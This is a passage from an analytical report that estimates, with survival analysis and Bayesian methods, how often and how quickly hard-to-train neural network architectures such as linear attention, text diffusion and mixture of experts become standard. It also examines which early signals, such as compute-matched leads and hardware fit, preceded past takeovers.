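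The training disadvantage may also shrink as developers run short of new text. Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues found in 2025 that diffusion models overtake ordinary ones when training repeats limited data many times, presumably because each pass hides different tokens. Google DeepMind has since released DiffusionGemma, so a major developer is still investing. But none of the 13 large models from autumn 2026 is a text diffusion model. This design is younger than most of the others and still improving, so it is too early to call it a failure.

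### The other six

**Neural Turing machines** (2014) give a neural network a separate memory that it learns to read from and write to. A 2016 successor set a record on a benchmark of short reasoning puzzles. Training was slow and sometimes failed completely, and each memory step had to wait for the one before. Transformers then offered an easier way to look up information, by attending to earlier tokens. No leading model uses the original design in 2026.

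**Neural ODEs** (2018) replace a stack of layers with an equation for how the vector changes continuously, d*z*/d*t* = *f*(*z*, *t*), which a numerical solver solves. They nearly matched an ordinary network on MNIST with about a third as many weights, but the solver tended to need more steps as training went on. They are still used in scientific modeling and for irregularly timed data. Several leading image generators use a descendant called flow matching, which avoids running the solver during training.

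**Learned sparse attention** goes back to at least 2020, when the Routing Transformer grouped tokens so that each attended only to its own group. Choosing which tokens to attend to gives no gradient, and reading them from scattered places in memory is slow. DeepSeek got around the gradient problem in September 2025 by first training a small selector to imitate ordinary attention. A narrow majority of large open models now use learned sparse attention, but that majority has not yet lasted the full year that the count requires.

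**Kolmogorov-Arnold networks** (2024) learn a small curve for each connection instead of a single number, as ordinary networks do. Their inventors reported that they fit formulas well but typically trained ten times slower than ordinary layers. Later that year, another group compared the two designs at equal size and computation, and ordinary layers did better on most tasks other than fitting formulas. In 2026, Kolmogorov-Arnold networks remain a tool for small scientific problems.

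**Tokenizer-free models** are older than transformers. By 2011, researchers had trained recurrent networks to write text one character at a time. The first competitive tokenizer-free transformers came in 2021. English text is about four times longer in bytes than in tokens, so most later work has tried to group the bytes again inside the model. Meta's Byte Latent Transformer matched a Llama 3 model at 8 billion weights in December 2024, but none of the large models from autumn 2026 appears to use the approach.

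**Ternary-weight models** store each weight as −1, 0 or 1, which takes about 1.6 bits instead of the usual 16. Rounding blocks the gradient, because changing an underlying weight from 0.30 to 0.31 still gives 0. Training programs therefore keep the precise weights and ignore the rounding when they compute gradients. The idea worked on small networks in 2014 and on language models with 3 billion weights in 2024. No leading model in the gallery uses it, and most developers who want smaller weights round them to 4 or 8 bits instead.

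These are the start dates for all ten, under the looser rule for stalled designs:

| Architecture | First working version | First competitive result | A later date someone could defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule networks | 2017 | 2017 | – |
| Neural Turing machines | 2014 | 2016 | – |
| Neural ODEs | 2018 | 2018 | – |
| Deep equilibrium models | 2019 | 2019 | – |
| Linear attention and state space models | 2020 | 2021 | 2023, for language |
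| Learned sparse attention | 2020 | 2020 | 2025, for large models |
| Kolmogorov-Arnold networks | 2024 | 2024 | – |
| Tokenizer-free models | 2011 | 2021 | 2024, for large models |
| Text diffusion models | 2021 | 2023 | 2025, for large models |
| Ternary-weight models | 2014 | 2016 | 2024, for language |

The date for linear attention could also be much earlier. Jürgen Schmidhuber described a network with almost the same update rule in 1991.

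### How to count a partial adoption

Linear attention is hard to classify as a success or a failure. It makes up three quarters of the layers in Qwen3-Next, but most leading models don't use it at all. Any tally of adopted architectures needs a rule for counting designs that are used in only some layers of a hybrid model.

Mixture of experts replaces only the feedforward part of a transformer and still counts as adopted. For consistency, a model should count as using any design that handles part of its main computation, even if other layers do something else. The design must still meet the usual majority and one-year conditions, and linear attention falls well short of them.

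This test is generous in one respect, because it would count linear attention as standard even if every developer used only one linear layer in a stack of 48 and that layer did very little. The share of layers is worth reporting alongside the share of models, particularly for latent reasoning, where a developer can loop only some of the blocks.

Giving linear attention half a point would raise the adoption rate from 6 out of 16 (37.5 percent) to 6.5 (41 percent). Giving full credit to both linear attention and learned sparse attention would raise it to 8 out of 16 (50 percent).

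### The Frankle-Rush wager

A public bet between two researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, depends on a similar question of definition. According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a prediction market that copies the bet, the proposition is that on January 1, 2027, a "Transformer-like model" will still have the best results on most language-processing benchmarks. Frankle says yes and Rush says no.

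Rush made the bet because of S4, and took the "no" side partly out of optimism that a small lab could still come up with something radically new. But in an October 2022 interview with Potts (*Podcast episode*, 2022), Rush already expected to lose. Training a very large model means planning years ahead and collecting the hardware, so developers avoid big architectural risks even if something better exists.

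The terms don't define "Transformer-like". One Manifold trader reported that Rush, when asked, said mixture of experts counts as a transformer as long as the experts are transformers. Another trader raised hybrids such as Jamba, but there was no clear ruling. In the interview, Rush was unsure whether a diffusion model built mostly from transformer blocks would count, and said the two of them would have to discuss it.

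With less than four weeks to go, none of this is likely to matter. Hybrids still contain attention, no text diffusion model leads the field, and GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a transformer with a loop. Manifold has shown a 64 percent chance that Frankle's side wins, while 19 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus (2024) gave 98 percent on a very similar question. The higher figure looks right. Frankle would probably win even if every leading model switched most of its layers to linear attention, which would make linear attention standard by the counting rule above.

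## Estimating the lag and the failure rate

The table below lists all 16 cases by the length of the wait after the first competitive result. A plus sign marks a wait that hasn't ended, so 9+ means at least nine years as of December 2026. The choice of cases and the estimates that follow are this report's own.

| Architecture | First working version | First competitive result | Became standard | Years from first working version | Years from competitive result |
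|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 1989 | 2012 | 2013 | 24 | 1 |
| Transformers | 2017 | 2017 | 2018 | 1 | 1 |
| LSTMs | 1997 | 2014 | 2016 | 19 | 2 |
| GANs | 2014 | 2015 | 2017 | 3 | 2 |
| Image diffusion models | 2015 | 2020 | 2022 | 7 | 2 |
| Kolmogorov-Arnold networks | 2024 | 2024 | None by December 2026 | 2+ | 2+ |
| Text diffusion models | 2021 | 2023 | None by December 2026 | 5+ | 3+ |
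| Linear attention and state space models | 2020 | 2021 | None by December 2026 | 6+ | 5+ |
| Tokenizer-free models | 2011 | 2021 | None by December 2026 | 15+ | 5+ |
| Learned sparse attention | 2020 | 2020 | None by December 2026 | 6+ | 6+ |
| Deep equilibrium models | 2019 | 2019 | None by December 2026 | 7+ | 7+ |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 2017 | 2025 | 34 | 8 |
| Neural ODEs | 2018 | 2018 | None by December 2026 | 8+ | 8+ |
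| Capsule networks | 2017 | 2017 | None by December 2026 | 9+ | 9+ |
| Neural Turing machines | 2014 | 2016 | None by December 2026 | 12+ | 10+ |
| Ternary-weight models | 2014 | 2016 | None by December 2026 | 12+ | 10+ |

The lags are differences between calendar years, so a lag of 2 can mean anything from just over one year to just under three. This rounding has a surprisingly large effect on one of the results.

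### Why averaging the successes understates the wait

The six adopted architectures took an average of 2.7 years to become standard after their first competitive result, with a median of two years. These figures leave out designs that were never adopted, so they don't show that a promising design will catch on in two or three years.

Suppose ten designs all have their first success in 2020, and one of them becomes standard each year from 2021 to 2030. The average wait is 5.5 years. But at the end of 2023, only the designs with waits of one, two and three years have become standard, so someone who averages the completed cases gets two years and misses the seven slower designs.

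The same thing happens in the table. For the ten architectures that haven't become standard, the wait is already 6.5 years on average, more than twice as long as it was for those that have. Some may never become standard, and those would have no lag to include in an average.

This problem is clearest in lists of successful ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogs innovations that open frontier models use, such as the transformer, RMSNorm and FlashAttention. That sample is sensible for studying how much computation the innovations took to develop, but it can't provide a failure rate because everything in it was adopted.

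### The Kaplan-Meier estimate

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when a study ends while some patients are still alive. Their usual tool is the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which uses each case for as long as anyone could observe it:

*S*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *dᵢ*/*nᵢ*), multiplied over every time *tᵢ* up to *t* at which an adoption happened.

Here *S*(*t*) is the estimated probability that an architecture is still not standard after *t* years, *nᵢ* is the number of cases still waiting just before time *tᵢ*, and *dᵢ* is the number that become standard at that time. Text diffusion, with a wait of 3+ years, counts among the waiting cases through year three and then leaves the calculation without counting as a success or a failure.

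We count years from each case's first competitive result, when none of the 16 is standard yet. Two become standard in year one, so *S*(1) = 14/16 = 0.875. Three of the remaining 14 become standard in year two, so *S*(2) = 0.875 × 11/14 = 0.6875.

The next adoption is mixture of experts, in year eight. By then six of the 11 remaining cases have left the calculation because their first competitive result is too recent. One adoption among the other five gives *S*(8) = 0.6875 × 4/5 = 0.55.

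The table shows the same calculation for both start dates.

| Start date | Year | Still waiting (*n*) | Adopted (*d*) | *S*(*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First competitive result | 1 | 16 | 2 | 0.875 |
| | 2 | 14 | 3 | 0.688 |
| | 8 | 5 | 1 | 0.550 |
| First working version | 1 | 16 | 1 | 0.938 |
| | 3 | 14 | 1 | 0.871 |
| | 7 | 10 | 1 | 0.783 |
| | 19 | 3 | 1 | 0.522 |
| | 24 | 2 | 1 | 0.261 |
| | 34 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

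About 31 percent of architectures become standard within two years of the competitive result, and 45 percent within eight. The share not yet standard never drops to one half, so the median wait is more than ten years, compared with two years for the successes alone. The 45 percent figure is very uncertain, with the usual margin of error running from about 15 to 75 percent.

The estimated median wait from the first working version is 24 years, but the late part of that curve is not very reliable. It falls to zero, which would mean that every architecture eventually succeeds. This happens because the class includes only three architectures that first worked before 2011, all of which succeeded (convolutional networks, mixture of experts and LSTMs), and omits the failures of that era.

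### When some designs have failed for good

The calculation so far assumes that every unadopted architecture could still become standard, which is optimistic for capsule networks. An alternative is to count a design as failed if nobody trained it at large scale (here, at least a billion weights) within five years of its first competitive result.

By this rule five designs have failed: capsule networks, neural Turing machines, neural ODEs, deep equilibrium models and ternary-weight models. Five others are still undecided. Linear attention, tokenizer-free models and text diffusion all reached several billion weights in time. Learned sparse attention barely qualifies, because of DeepSeek's 2025 model, and Kolmogorov-Arnold networks are only two years old.

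Failure and adoption are now competing outcomes: one prevents the other, just as a patient who dies of a heart attack can't later die of cancer. An ordinary Kaplan-Meier estimate of cancer deaths doesn't account for this if it removes the heart attack victims as though they had moved away, because it assumes that people who left had the same prospects as those who stayed. According to *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research*, researchers have read such estimates as describing "an ideal world" in which the other outcomes don't exist.

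If the five failures among the 16 architectures are treated as dropping out of the data at year five, mixture of experts is the only case still waiting at year eight. Its adoption then reduces *S* to zero, so the estimate is that 100 percent of architectures become standard within eight years, even though five of the 16 failed. *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions* warns about this kind of overestimate.

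The correct calculation handles adoption and failure separately. For each outcome, it multiplies the probability that a design is still waiting, meaning neither adopted nor failed, by the share of waiting designs that reach that outcome at that time, then adds up the results over time. At year five, 68.75 percent of designs are still waiting. Five of the nine cases still under observation then fail, so the probability of failure is 0.6875 × 5/9, or 38 percent. That leaves 31 percent adopted, 38 percent failed and 31 percent open.

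So the two treatments agree that 31 percent are standard by year five. They differ about the rest. If every unadopted design is still open, the eventual share could be anywhere from 31 to 100 percent. If the stalled designs have failed, it can't exceed 62 percent. (Carrying the second calculation to year eight gives exactly 62 percent, because mixture of experts is again the only case left and receives all of the remaining probability. That figure is better read as a ceiling.)

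Neither treatment is quite right. A neglected architecture can come back, unlike a patient who has died. Under the rule, ternary-weight models count as dead in 2021, three years before researchers trained them with 3 billion weights. Convolutional networks, LSTMs and mixture of experts would also have counted as dead during the 1990s or early 2000s if the rule had been applied from the first working version of each. Assuming that failure and adoption are unrelated doesn't solve the problem either. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls that assumption "untestable and unjustifiable", and for architectures it is surely false, because a design that nobody trains at scale was probably not about to become standard.

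### What share ever becomes standard

Six of 16 is 37.5 percent, but a small sample is compatible with a wide range of true rates. A Beta distribution describes that range. Suppose that, before looking at any cases, every adoption rate *p* from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. After *a* adoptions and *b* non-adoptions, the probability of each rate is proportional to

*p*ᵃ(1 − *p*)ᵇ,

which is the Beta(*a* + 1, *b* + 1) distribution. Its average is (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 2).

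With six adoptions and ten non-adoptions, the distribution for the adoption rate is Beta(7, 11). Its mean is 7/18, or 39 percent, and its middle 95 percent runs from 18 to 62 percent. The data are therefore consistent with one in five hard-to-train designs taking over, or with more than half doing so.

The 16 cases aren't independent, so this interval is too narrow. If they carry only as much information as eight independent cases, with three adopted, the interval widens to 14 to 70 percent.

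The calculation also counts all ten unadopted designs as permanent failures. If the five that the large-scale rule leaves open all become standard eventually, the estimate rises to 67 percent, with an interval of 44 to 86 percent. But the calculation omits failed designs that nobody wrote about, and adding ten of those would lower the estimate to 25 percent. Ten unrecorded failures seem more plausible than five more successes, so the true rate is probably below 39 percent.

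### The chances of a proposal that is already two years old

A new design's chance of success is less useful to a forecaster than the chance for one that has already been around for a while. Suppose a proposal had its first competitive result *t* years ago and still isn't standard. Of all proposals, a share *S*(*t*) reach that point. A share *S*(*t* + *h*) are still waiting *h* years later, so the difference between them became standard in the meantime. Dividing by *S*(*t*) restricts the calculation to proposals that were still waiting at time *t*:

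*P*(adopted in the next *h* years) = 1 − *S*(*t* + *h*)/*S*(*t*).

*Conditional recurrence-free survival after curative esophagectomy* uses the same ratio for cancer patients. It divides survival at seven years by survival at two to get the chance that someone who has survived two years will survive another five.

For architectures, *S*(2) and *S*(7) are both 0.6875, so the estimated chance of adoption in the next five years is 1 − *S*(7)/*S*(2), or zero. The estimates for one year and three years are also zero. These can't be taken literally, because they are zero only because none of the cases happened to become standard between years three and seven. One did in year eight, and there is no reason to think adoption is more likely in that year than in the years just before it.

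A smoother estimate assumes a constant yearly adoption rate after year two. The cases not yet adopted by then total 51 further years of waiting, during which one was adopted. The rate is 1/51, or about 2 percent a year, and the chance of adoption within *h* years is 1 − exp(−*h*/51).

| Estimate for a proposal two years old | Next year | Next 3 years | Next 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan-Meier, from competitive result | 0% | 0% | 0% |
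| Constant rate after year two | 2% | 6% | 9% |
| Constant rate, stalled designs count as failed | 3% | 9% | 11% |
| Kaplan-Meier, from first working version | 7% | 7% | 16% |

Counting the stalled designs as failed raises the estimates slightly, because those designs stop adding waiting time after year five. The single adoption is then spread over 32 years instead of 51. A proposal that survives year five has better prospects under this count, but more than half don't survive it.

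One adoption is very little to base a rate on, because by itself it is compatible with a five-year chance of adoption anywhere from almost zero to 42 percent.

The estimate depends more on the proposal's age than on the choice of method. For a one-year-old proposal, the Kaplan-Meier estimate of the chance of becoming standard in the next year is 3/14, or 21 percent. For a two-year-old proposal, the Kaplan-Meier estimate is 0 percent and the smoother estimate is 2 percent. The drop is partly real, since most takeovers follow soon after a clear win, but rounding dates to calendar years makes it look much sharper than it can be.

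### Moving the dates

The end dates of the fast cases are better supported than one might expect, though most could shift by a year.

The date for transformers is the firmest. In *Findings of the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT18)*, Bojar, Federmann and colleagues (2018) counted 29 competing systems based on the transformer, four on the older recurrent design with attention, three phrase-based systems and two rule-based ones. *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes the transformer's share as "virtually all systems", though it was closer to three quarters, still a clear majority.

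Most ImageNet entrants had switched to convolutional networks by 2013, and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* reports that almost all of the 36 teams used them in 2014. The date for LSTMs is less clear. *LSTM* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015) already described them as the state of the art for a variety of problems, but *The Ecological Footprint of Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2022) says phrase-based translation dominated until about 2016, so 2015 and 2017 are both defensible. GANs had certainly become standard by September 2018, when *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* placed them at the forefront of image generation.

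Diffusion models probably overtook GANs in image generation in 2022, though early 2023 is possible. In May 2021, *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* still credited GANs with the best results on most image generation tasks. In March 2022, *A survey on GANs for computer vision* found diffusion promising but noted that few works on it existed. By May 2023, *Beware of diffusion models for synthesizing medical images* said that diffusion had "primarily overtaken GANs".

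Mixture of experts is the slow case, and outside evidence also supports 2025 as the year it became standard. According to ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs*, every major open-weight frontier model of 2025 and 2026 uses it.

Moving all five fast cases one year later raises a two-year-old proposal's chance of adoption in the next year from zero to 23 percent. LSTMs, GANs and diffusion models then become standard in year three instead of year two, and they make up 3 of the 13 cases still waiting at that point. The share adopted within three years hardly changes, rising from 31 to 33 percent.

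Counting papers instead of leading systems would change the results more. *Citations Are Late* (Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko, 2026) used a language model to classify the abstracts of language-processing papers from 2013 to 2022. Recurrent models peaked at 43 percent of papers in 2016, the same year as the LSTM end date used here, and fell to 7 percent by 2022. Transformers rose from zero to 47 percent. If an architecture had to appear in a majority of papers to count as standard, neither would have qualified by 2022, even though transformers had dominated the leading translation systems for four years. Many papers cover older methods and small problems, so an architecture's share of papers is a poor measure of what leading developers use.

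Using later, still defensible start dates for five of the stalled designs also shortens their waits, which raises a two-year-old proposal's five-year chance of becoming standard from 9 to 14 percent.

Mixture of experts has the most doubtful date for a first working version. *Tackling Multimodal Learning Challenges with Mixture-of-Expert* (2026) traces the idea to 1991, as papers typically do. Starting in 2017 instead cuts the median wait from 24 years to 19.

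### Changing the cases

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Its last column uses the constant rate after year two, except in the row with later end dates. That row uses the Kaplan-Meier figure, which is more appropriate because the adoptions cluster in year three.

| Change | Adopted | Estimated share ever adopted (95% interval) | Adopted within 3 years | Chance for a two-year-old proposal in the next 5 years |
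|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 16 | 39% (18–62) | 31% | 9% |
| Count from first working version | 6 of 16 | 39% (18–62) | 13% | 16% |
| Later start dates for five stalled designs | 6 of 16 | 39% (18–62) | 34% | 14% |
| End dates one year later for the five fast cases | 6 of 16 | 39% (18–62) | 33% | 23% |
| Drop mixture of experts | 5 of 15 | 35% (15–59) | 33% | 0% |
| Count partial adoption as success | 8 of 16 | 50% (28–72) | 31% | 26% |
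| Only competitive results after 2017 | 1 of 8 | 20% (3–48) | 13% | 0% |

The estimated chance of an older proposal becoming standard depends heavily on mixture of experts. Without that case, no architecture in the class became standard after year two, and the estimate is zero. Dropping any other single case leaves the estimate between 9 and 11 percent and the share ever adopted between 35 and 41 percent. The start date used for mixture of experts also matters. Counting from the Switch Transformer in 2021 moves its adoption from year eight to year four, and raises the Kaplan-Meier chance of a two-year-old proposal becoming standard in the next five years from zero to 11 percent.

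In the partial-adoption row, both linear attention and learned sparse attention count as successes, linear attention from 2025, when several developers had released large hybrid models, and sparse attention from 2026. Including them nearly triples the five-year chance, because both designs caught on several years after their first competitive result. The case for linear attention is weaker, because only 24 of the 93 models dated 2026 in Raschka's gallery have linear-attention or state space layers.

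Of the eight designs that became competitive after 2017, only image diffusion became standard, compared with five of the eight earlier designs. If we instead date designs by their first working version, none of the six from after 2017 has become standard.

That could mean takeovers have become rarer, perhaps because transformers are harder to displace than their predecessors were. But if the six successes were scattered at random among the 16 cases, a split at least as uneven as five and one would occur about 12 percent of the time. The newer designs have also had less time to take over, and the older half of the list is probably missing more of its failures. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) documents that individual models now come and go quickly in research, but this doesn't help settle the question, because a scientist can switch to a new model without training anything,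 whereas a developer has to risk a training run on a new architecture.

### Which results survive

The most robust finding is that about a third of designs become standard within three years of a competitive result, and later takeovers are much less frequent. This pattern holds in every version of the analysis that keeps the full class of designs and counts from the competitive result. It disappears if the count starts from a design's first working version, because those waits range from one year to 34.

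The share of promising but hard-to-train designs that ever become standard can be estimated only roughly. The best estimates in the table run from 20 to 50 percent, and the intervals around them are wider still. On this evidence alone, it would be hard to defend a forecast that such a design will probably become standard, or that it has almost no chance.

A proposal two years past its first competitive result has about a 10 percent chance of becoming standard in the next five years, as a reasonable central estimate. Changing one assumption at a time gives estimates from zero to 26 percent, and combining the later end dates with the generous view of partial adoption raises the estimate to 41 percent. The one-year figure is too sensitive to rounding to be of much use. The 24-year median is unusable because it depends on three old successes and no old failures.

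## Which signals came before a takeover

The adoption rates so far treat every hard-to-train design alike. Six signals might help a forecaster tell the likely successes from the rest:

- The design beats the incumbent when both get the same amount of training computation, and its lead holds or grows with scale.
- Other groups have reproduced a simple recipe for training it.
- Training runs in parallel on existing chips.
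- Standard software libraries already run its operations quickly.
- A leading model uses it, not counting the one that gave the first competitive result.
- It removes a bottleneck that the incumbent's users already complain about.

The main danger in testing these signals is hindsight, because success itself attracts good software and flagship models to a design. A signal therefore counts here only if it appeared within two years of the first competitive result and before the takeover. The same two-year limit applies to the ten unadopted designs.

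| Architecture | Lead at equal computation | Reproduced recipe | Parallel training | Library support | Removes a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| LSTMs | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| GANs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transformers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Image diffusion models | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mixture of experts | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
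| Capsule networks | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Neural Turing machines | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Neural ODEs | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Deep equilibrium models | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Linear attention and state space models | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Learned sparse attention | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Kolmogorov-Arnold networks | No | No | No | No | No |
| Tokenizer-free models | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
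| Text diffusion models | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ternary-weight models | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table leaves out the leading-model signal because none of the 16 had it in time. Several other scores are judgment calls. For example, linear attention gets credit for a reproduced recipe because independent groups had trained versions of it by 2023, although some versions needed special starting values.

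### Leads at equal computation

Only two of the six adopted designs had won a compute-matched comparison, in which both architectures get the same amount of training computation. Mixture of experts won one in 2017, eight years before it became standard. Transformers won one in their first paper, where the larger of the two main models beat Google's LSTM system at English-to-German translation with about the same computation. The other four won tests that didn't equalize computation, so a forecaster who required a compute-matched win would have missed them.

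None of the unadopted designs had such a lead within two years, but linear attention got one later. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion weights. Some were ordinary transformers, and the rest were xLSTMs, relatives of linear attention that descend from the LSTM. The xLSTMs predicted text better at every level of training compute, over a roughly 30,000-fold range. Their memory update takes less compute than attention, so the same amount of compute can train a larger model.

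That is about as good as this kind of evidence gets, but it hasn't led to a takeover. One reason may be that Beck and colleagues compared xLSTMs with dense transformers in the style of Llama 2, from 2023, whereas by 2025 most new leading models were mixtures of experts with more efficient forms of attention. Another may be that average prediction error can hide poor recall. Hybrids with some ordinary attention largely fix the recall problem, and *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) predicted that its hybrid would generate text up to eight times faster than a transformer. Yet most leading models still don't use any linear layers.

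A lead can also be hard to see in small tests. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared how much training computation an LSTM and a modern transformer need to reach the same performance. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much at the lowest performance level they compared and 29 times as much at a higher one. Extending the trend to 2017 training budgets gives about 77 times.

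The saving grows because the transformer's error falls faster as the budget rises. Suppose that, with computation *C*, the LSTM's error above the lowest achievable level is *aC*^(−*α*) and the transformer's is *bC*^(−*β*), where *β* is larger than *α*. If an LSTM trains with computation *C*, a transformer can match it with *C* divided by

saving = (*a*/*b*)^(1/*β*) · *C*^(1 − *α*/*β*).

If *α* is three quarters of *β*, for example, a budget 10,000 times larger makes the saving ten times larger. If *α* and *β* are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found nearly the same saving at every scale for a bundle of later changes to the transformer, including RMSNorm, gated units and rotary position encoding.

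Earlier researchers had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of 3,360. Measured logarithmically, 88 percent of that factor came from two changes whose benefit depends on scale: the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and a better balance between model size and training data.

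These totals are extrapolations, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million weights. The LSTM may also have had poor settings, since few researchers have studied how to scale one. But forecasters still face the basic problem that a design might look only slightly better in a small test, or even worse, and then win at full size.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. The same team estimates that the efficiency advantage of successive mixture-of-experts models over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year as budgets rise, while their advantage over dense transformers stays at a factor of two. An architecture's growing lead over an old design therefore doesn't show that its lead over the current design is also growing.

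Nor can a forecaster simply extend the trend from medium-sized tests. Tay and colleagues fitted a line to each architecture's prediction quality against computation, so that a steeper slope meant better scaling. The ordinary transformer had a slope of 0.54, the version with gated units 0.49, and mixture of experts 0.23, about the same as the 0.25 for Performer, the linear-attention model. Gated units and mixture of experts both became standard. (The team had scaled its largest mixture of experts badly, but a reader in 2022 had no better slope to use.)

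### Recipes, chips and libraries

Five of the six adopted designs had a recipe that other groups could reproduce, usually by the time of the competitive result. The transformer's recipe was in the first paper, and diffusion's simple noise-prediction objective came with the 2020 result. Mixture of experts is the exception, because the main fixes for its training problems came four to five years after its first clear win. Four designs that were not adopted also had reproducible recipes.

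The counts for parallel training are the same, but here the exception is LSTMs, which took over translation even though they had to process each sentence word by word.

An architecture can succeed before it has good general-purpose software, as two of the six adopted designs did. Krizhevsky had to write his own GPU code for AlexNet in 2012, although Torch, a library for neural networks, had existed since 2002. The first large mixtures of experts also needed custom systems. For the other four designs, the basic operations were already available, so library support could have served as a predictor.

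### The hardware lottery

Recipes, parallel training and library support all depend partly on how well a design suits the hardware available at the time. Hooker argues that this fit often decides which ideas succeed. She starts from the Anna Karenina principle, that success requires many things to go right and lacking any one of them is enough to fail. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he couldn't get parts made precisely enough.

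Her main example is neural networks. By 1989 researchers had most of the necessary algorithms, including convolutional networks and the standard method of computing gradients. But they had to run these algorithms on ordinary processors, which fetch data from memory through a narrow channel and handle instructions largely one at a time. Such processors are very poorly suited to multiplying large matrices, which neural networks rely on. GPUs, developed for graphics and video games, do many simple multiplications at once. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

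Software had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, many AI researchers worked in LISP and Prolog, languages that made it easy to write logical rules and awkward to write neural networks. Hooker thinks this helped rule-based AI stay popular.

She expects the problem to get worse as chips become more specialized. In 2020, developing a new chip took two to three years and cost $30 million to $80 million. That investment paid off only if the chip's intended use lasted more than three years, so chip designers had good reason to optimize for models that already had customers. Anyone with a different kind of model then had to compete using chips built for the established ones.

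Her modern example was capsule networks, and her evidence came from Barham and Isard, Google researchers who had tried to build them. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), they argued that machine learning software had become very fast at a few large operations but inflexible about everything else. A capsule convolution multiplies small matrices where an ordinary convolution multiplies single numbers, and the standard libraries had no fast routine for this.

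According to a 2019 blog summary of the same title, capsules ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but were much harder to run fast on GPUs and Google's own AI chips. Tools that generate GPU code automatically were unreliable. In one test on an ordinary convolution, after an hour of searching, the generated code was still eight times slower than it should have been. Tensor Comprehensions, one such tool, beat hand-written code after about 17 minutes, but only for one of the many operations in a full model. The fastest practical option was to assemble capsules from existing library operations, which meant copying and rearranging about 100 times more data than necessary.

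This shows that capsule networks took a lot of resources to study, but not that they would have succeeded on better chips. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, disputed one of their main supposed advantages. Mitterreiter and colleagues concluded that the networks most likely can't scale beyond toy examples, because their central idea doesn't work as intended. Hooker herself admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

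The hardware lottery argument is easier to defend in a more modest form. According to *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), the hardware lottery affects which ideas researchers can practically pursue, but it doesn't prove that the losing designs were better. An architecture that trains efficiently attracts more benchmarks, better tools and more investment, and its success can then look inevitable.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that this concentration also speeds up progress, as it did after AlexNet. It suggests the field might be neglecting text diffusion, for example, for lack of efficient hardware. That example isn't very convincing, because text diffusion trains in parallel with standard operations and can generate text very quickly. Its main handicap has been that it needs more computation to reach the same quality.

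How well an architecture fits the hardware can also change. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) notes that researchers can influence chip design, and recommends that they develop algorithms for new hardware before it is widely available. Software can also improve the fit, as it did for mixture of experts. lambpetros writes that GPU programmers long avoided this kind of sparse computation because of its irregular memory access, until specialized code removed most of the penalty. lambpetros considers hardware compatibility a better early predictor of adoption than small-scale benchmarks and lists mixture of experts among the compatible designs, but in 2019 a forecaster would probably have called it a poor fit.

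Hardware fit is a useful signal only if the forecaster judges it in advance. Even then, it wouldn't have been enough to predict a takeover, since tokenizer-free, text diffusion and ternary-weight models all trained well on existing chips without becoming standard.

### Leading models and bottlenecks

The first flagship models mostly came too late to predict a takeover. In the fast cases, they arrived while it was happening. Google's LSTM translation system launched in the year LSTMs became standard in translation, and diffusion models took over image generation through the leading generators of 2022.

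Mixtral came out about a year before mixture of experts became standard, so its release gave some warning. Similar releases have been a misleading signal for linear attention. *SpectralShift* (2026) lists MiniMax-01, Nemotron-H, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear among the models that use it, but nearly two years after MiniMax-01, far fewer than half of models do, and MiniMax has dropped the design.

Removing a bottleneck is a weak signal for a different reason, which is that almost every serious proposal does it, since researchers choose problems that people complain about. All six adopted designs removed a bottleneck, but so did nine of the other ten.

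It matters more whether someone finds an easier way to fix the standard architecture's problem. Linear attention was meant to let models process long texts with less compute. FlashAttention then made ordinary attention two to four times faster and cut its memory use on long texts by a factor of 10 to 20, by lambpetros's figures, without changing its output. That removed much of the reason to switch. Forecasters can't score a fix like this before someone invents it.

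### From counts to a likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio measures how much a signal should change a forecast. It compares how common the signal was among adopted designs with how common it was among the others. Doctors use the same tool for test results, and *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* gives the rule in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio, where odds = *p*/(1 − *p*).

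With only 16 cases, a zero in the counts causes trouble. None of the unadopted designs had an early lead at equal computation, so the plain ratio would divide by zero and make success certain. The usual repair is to add one half to each count. If *a* of *m* adopted designs and *b* of *n* unadopted designs had the signal, then

likelihood ratio = [(*a* + 0.5)/(*m* + 1)] / [(*b* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1)].

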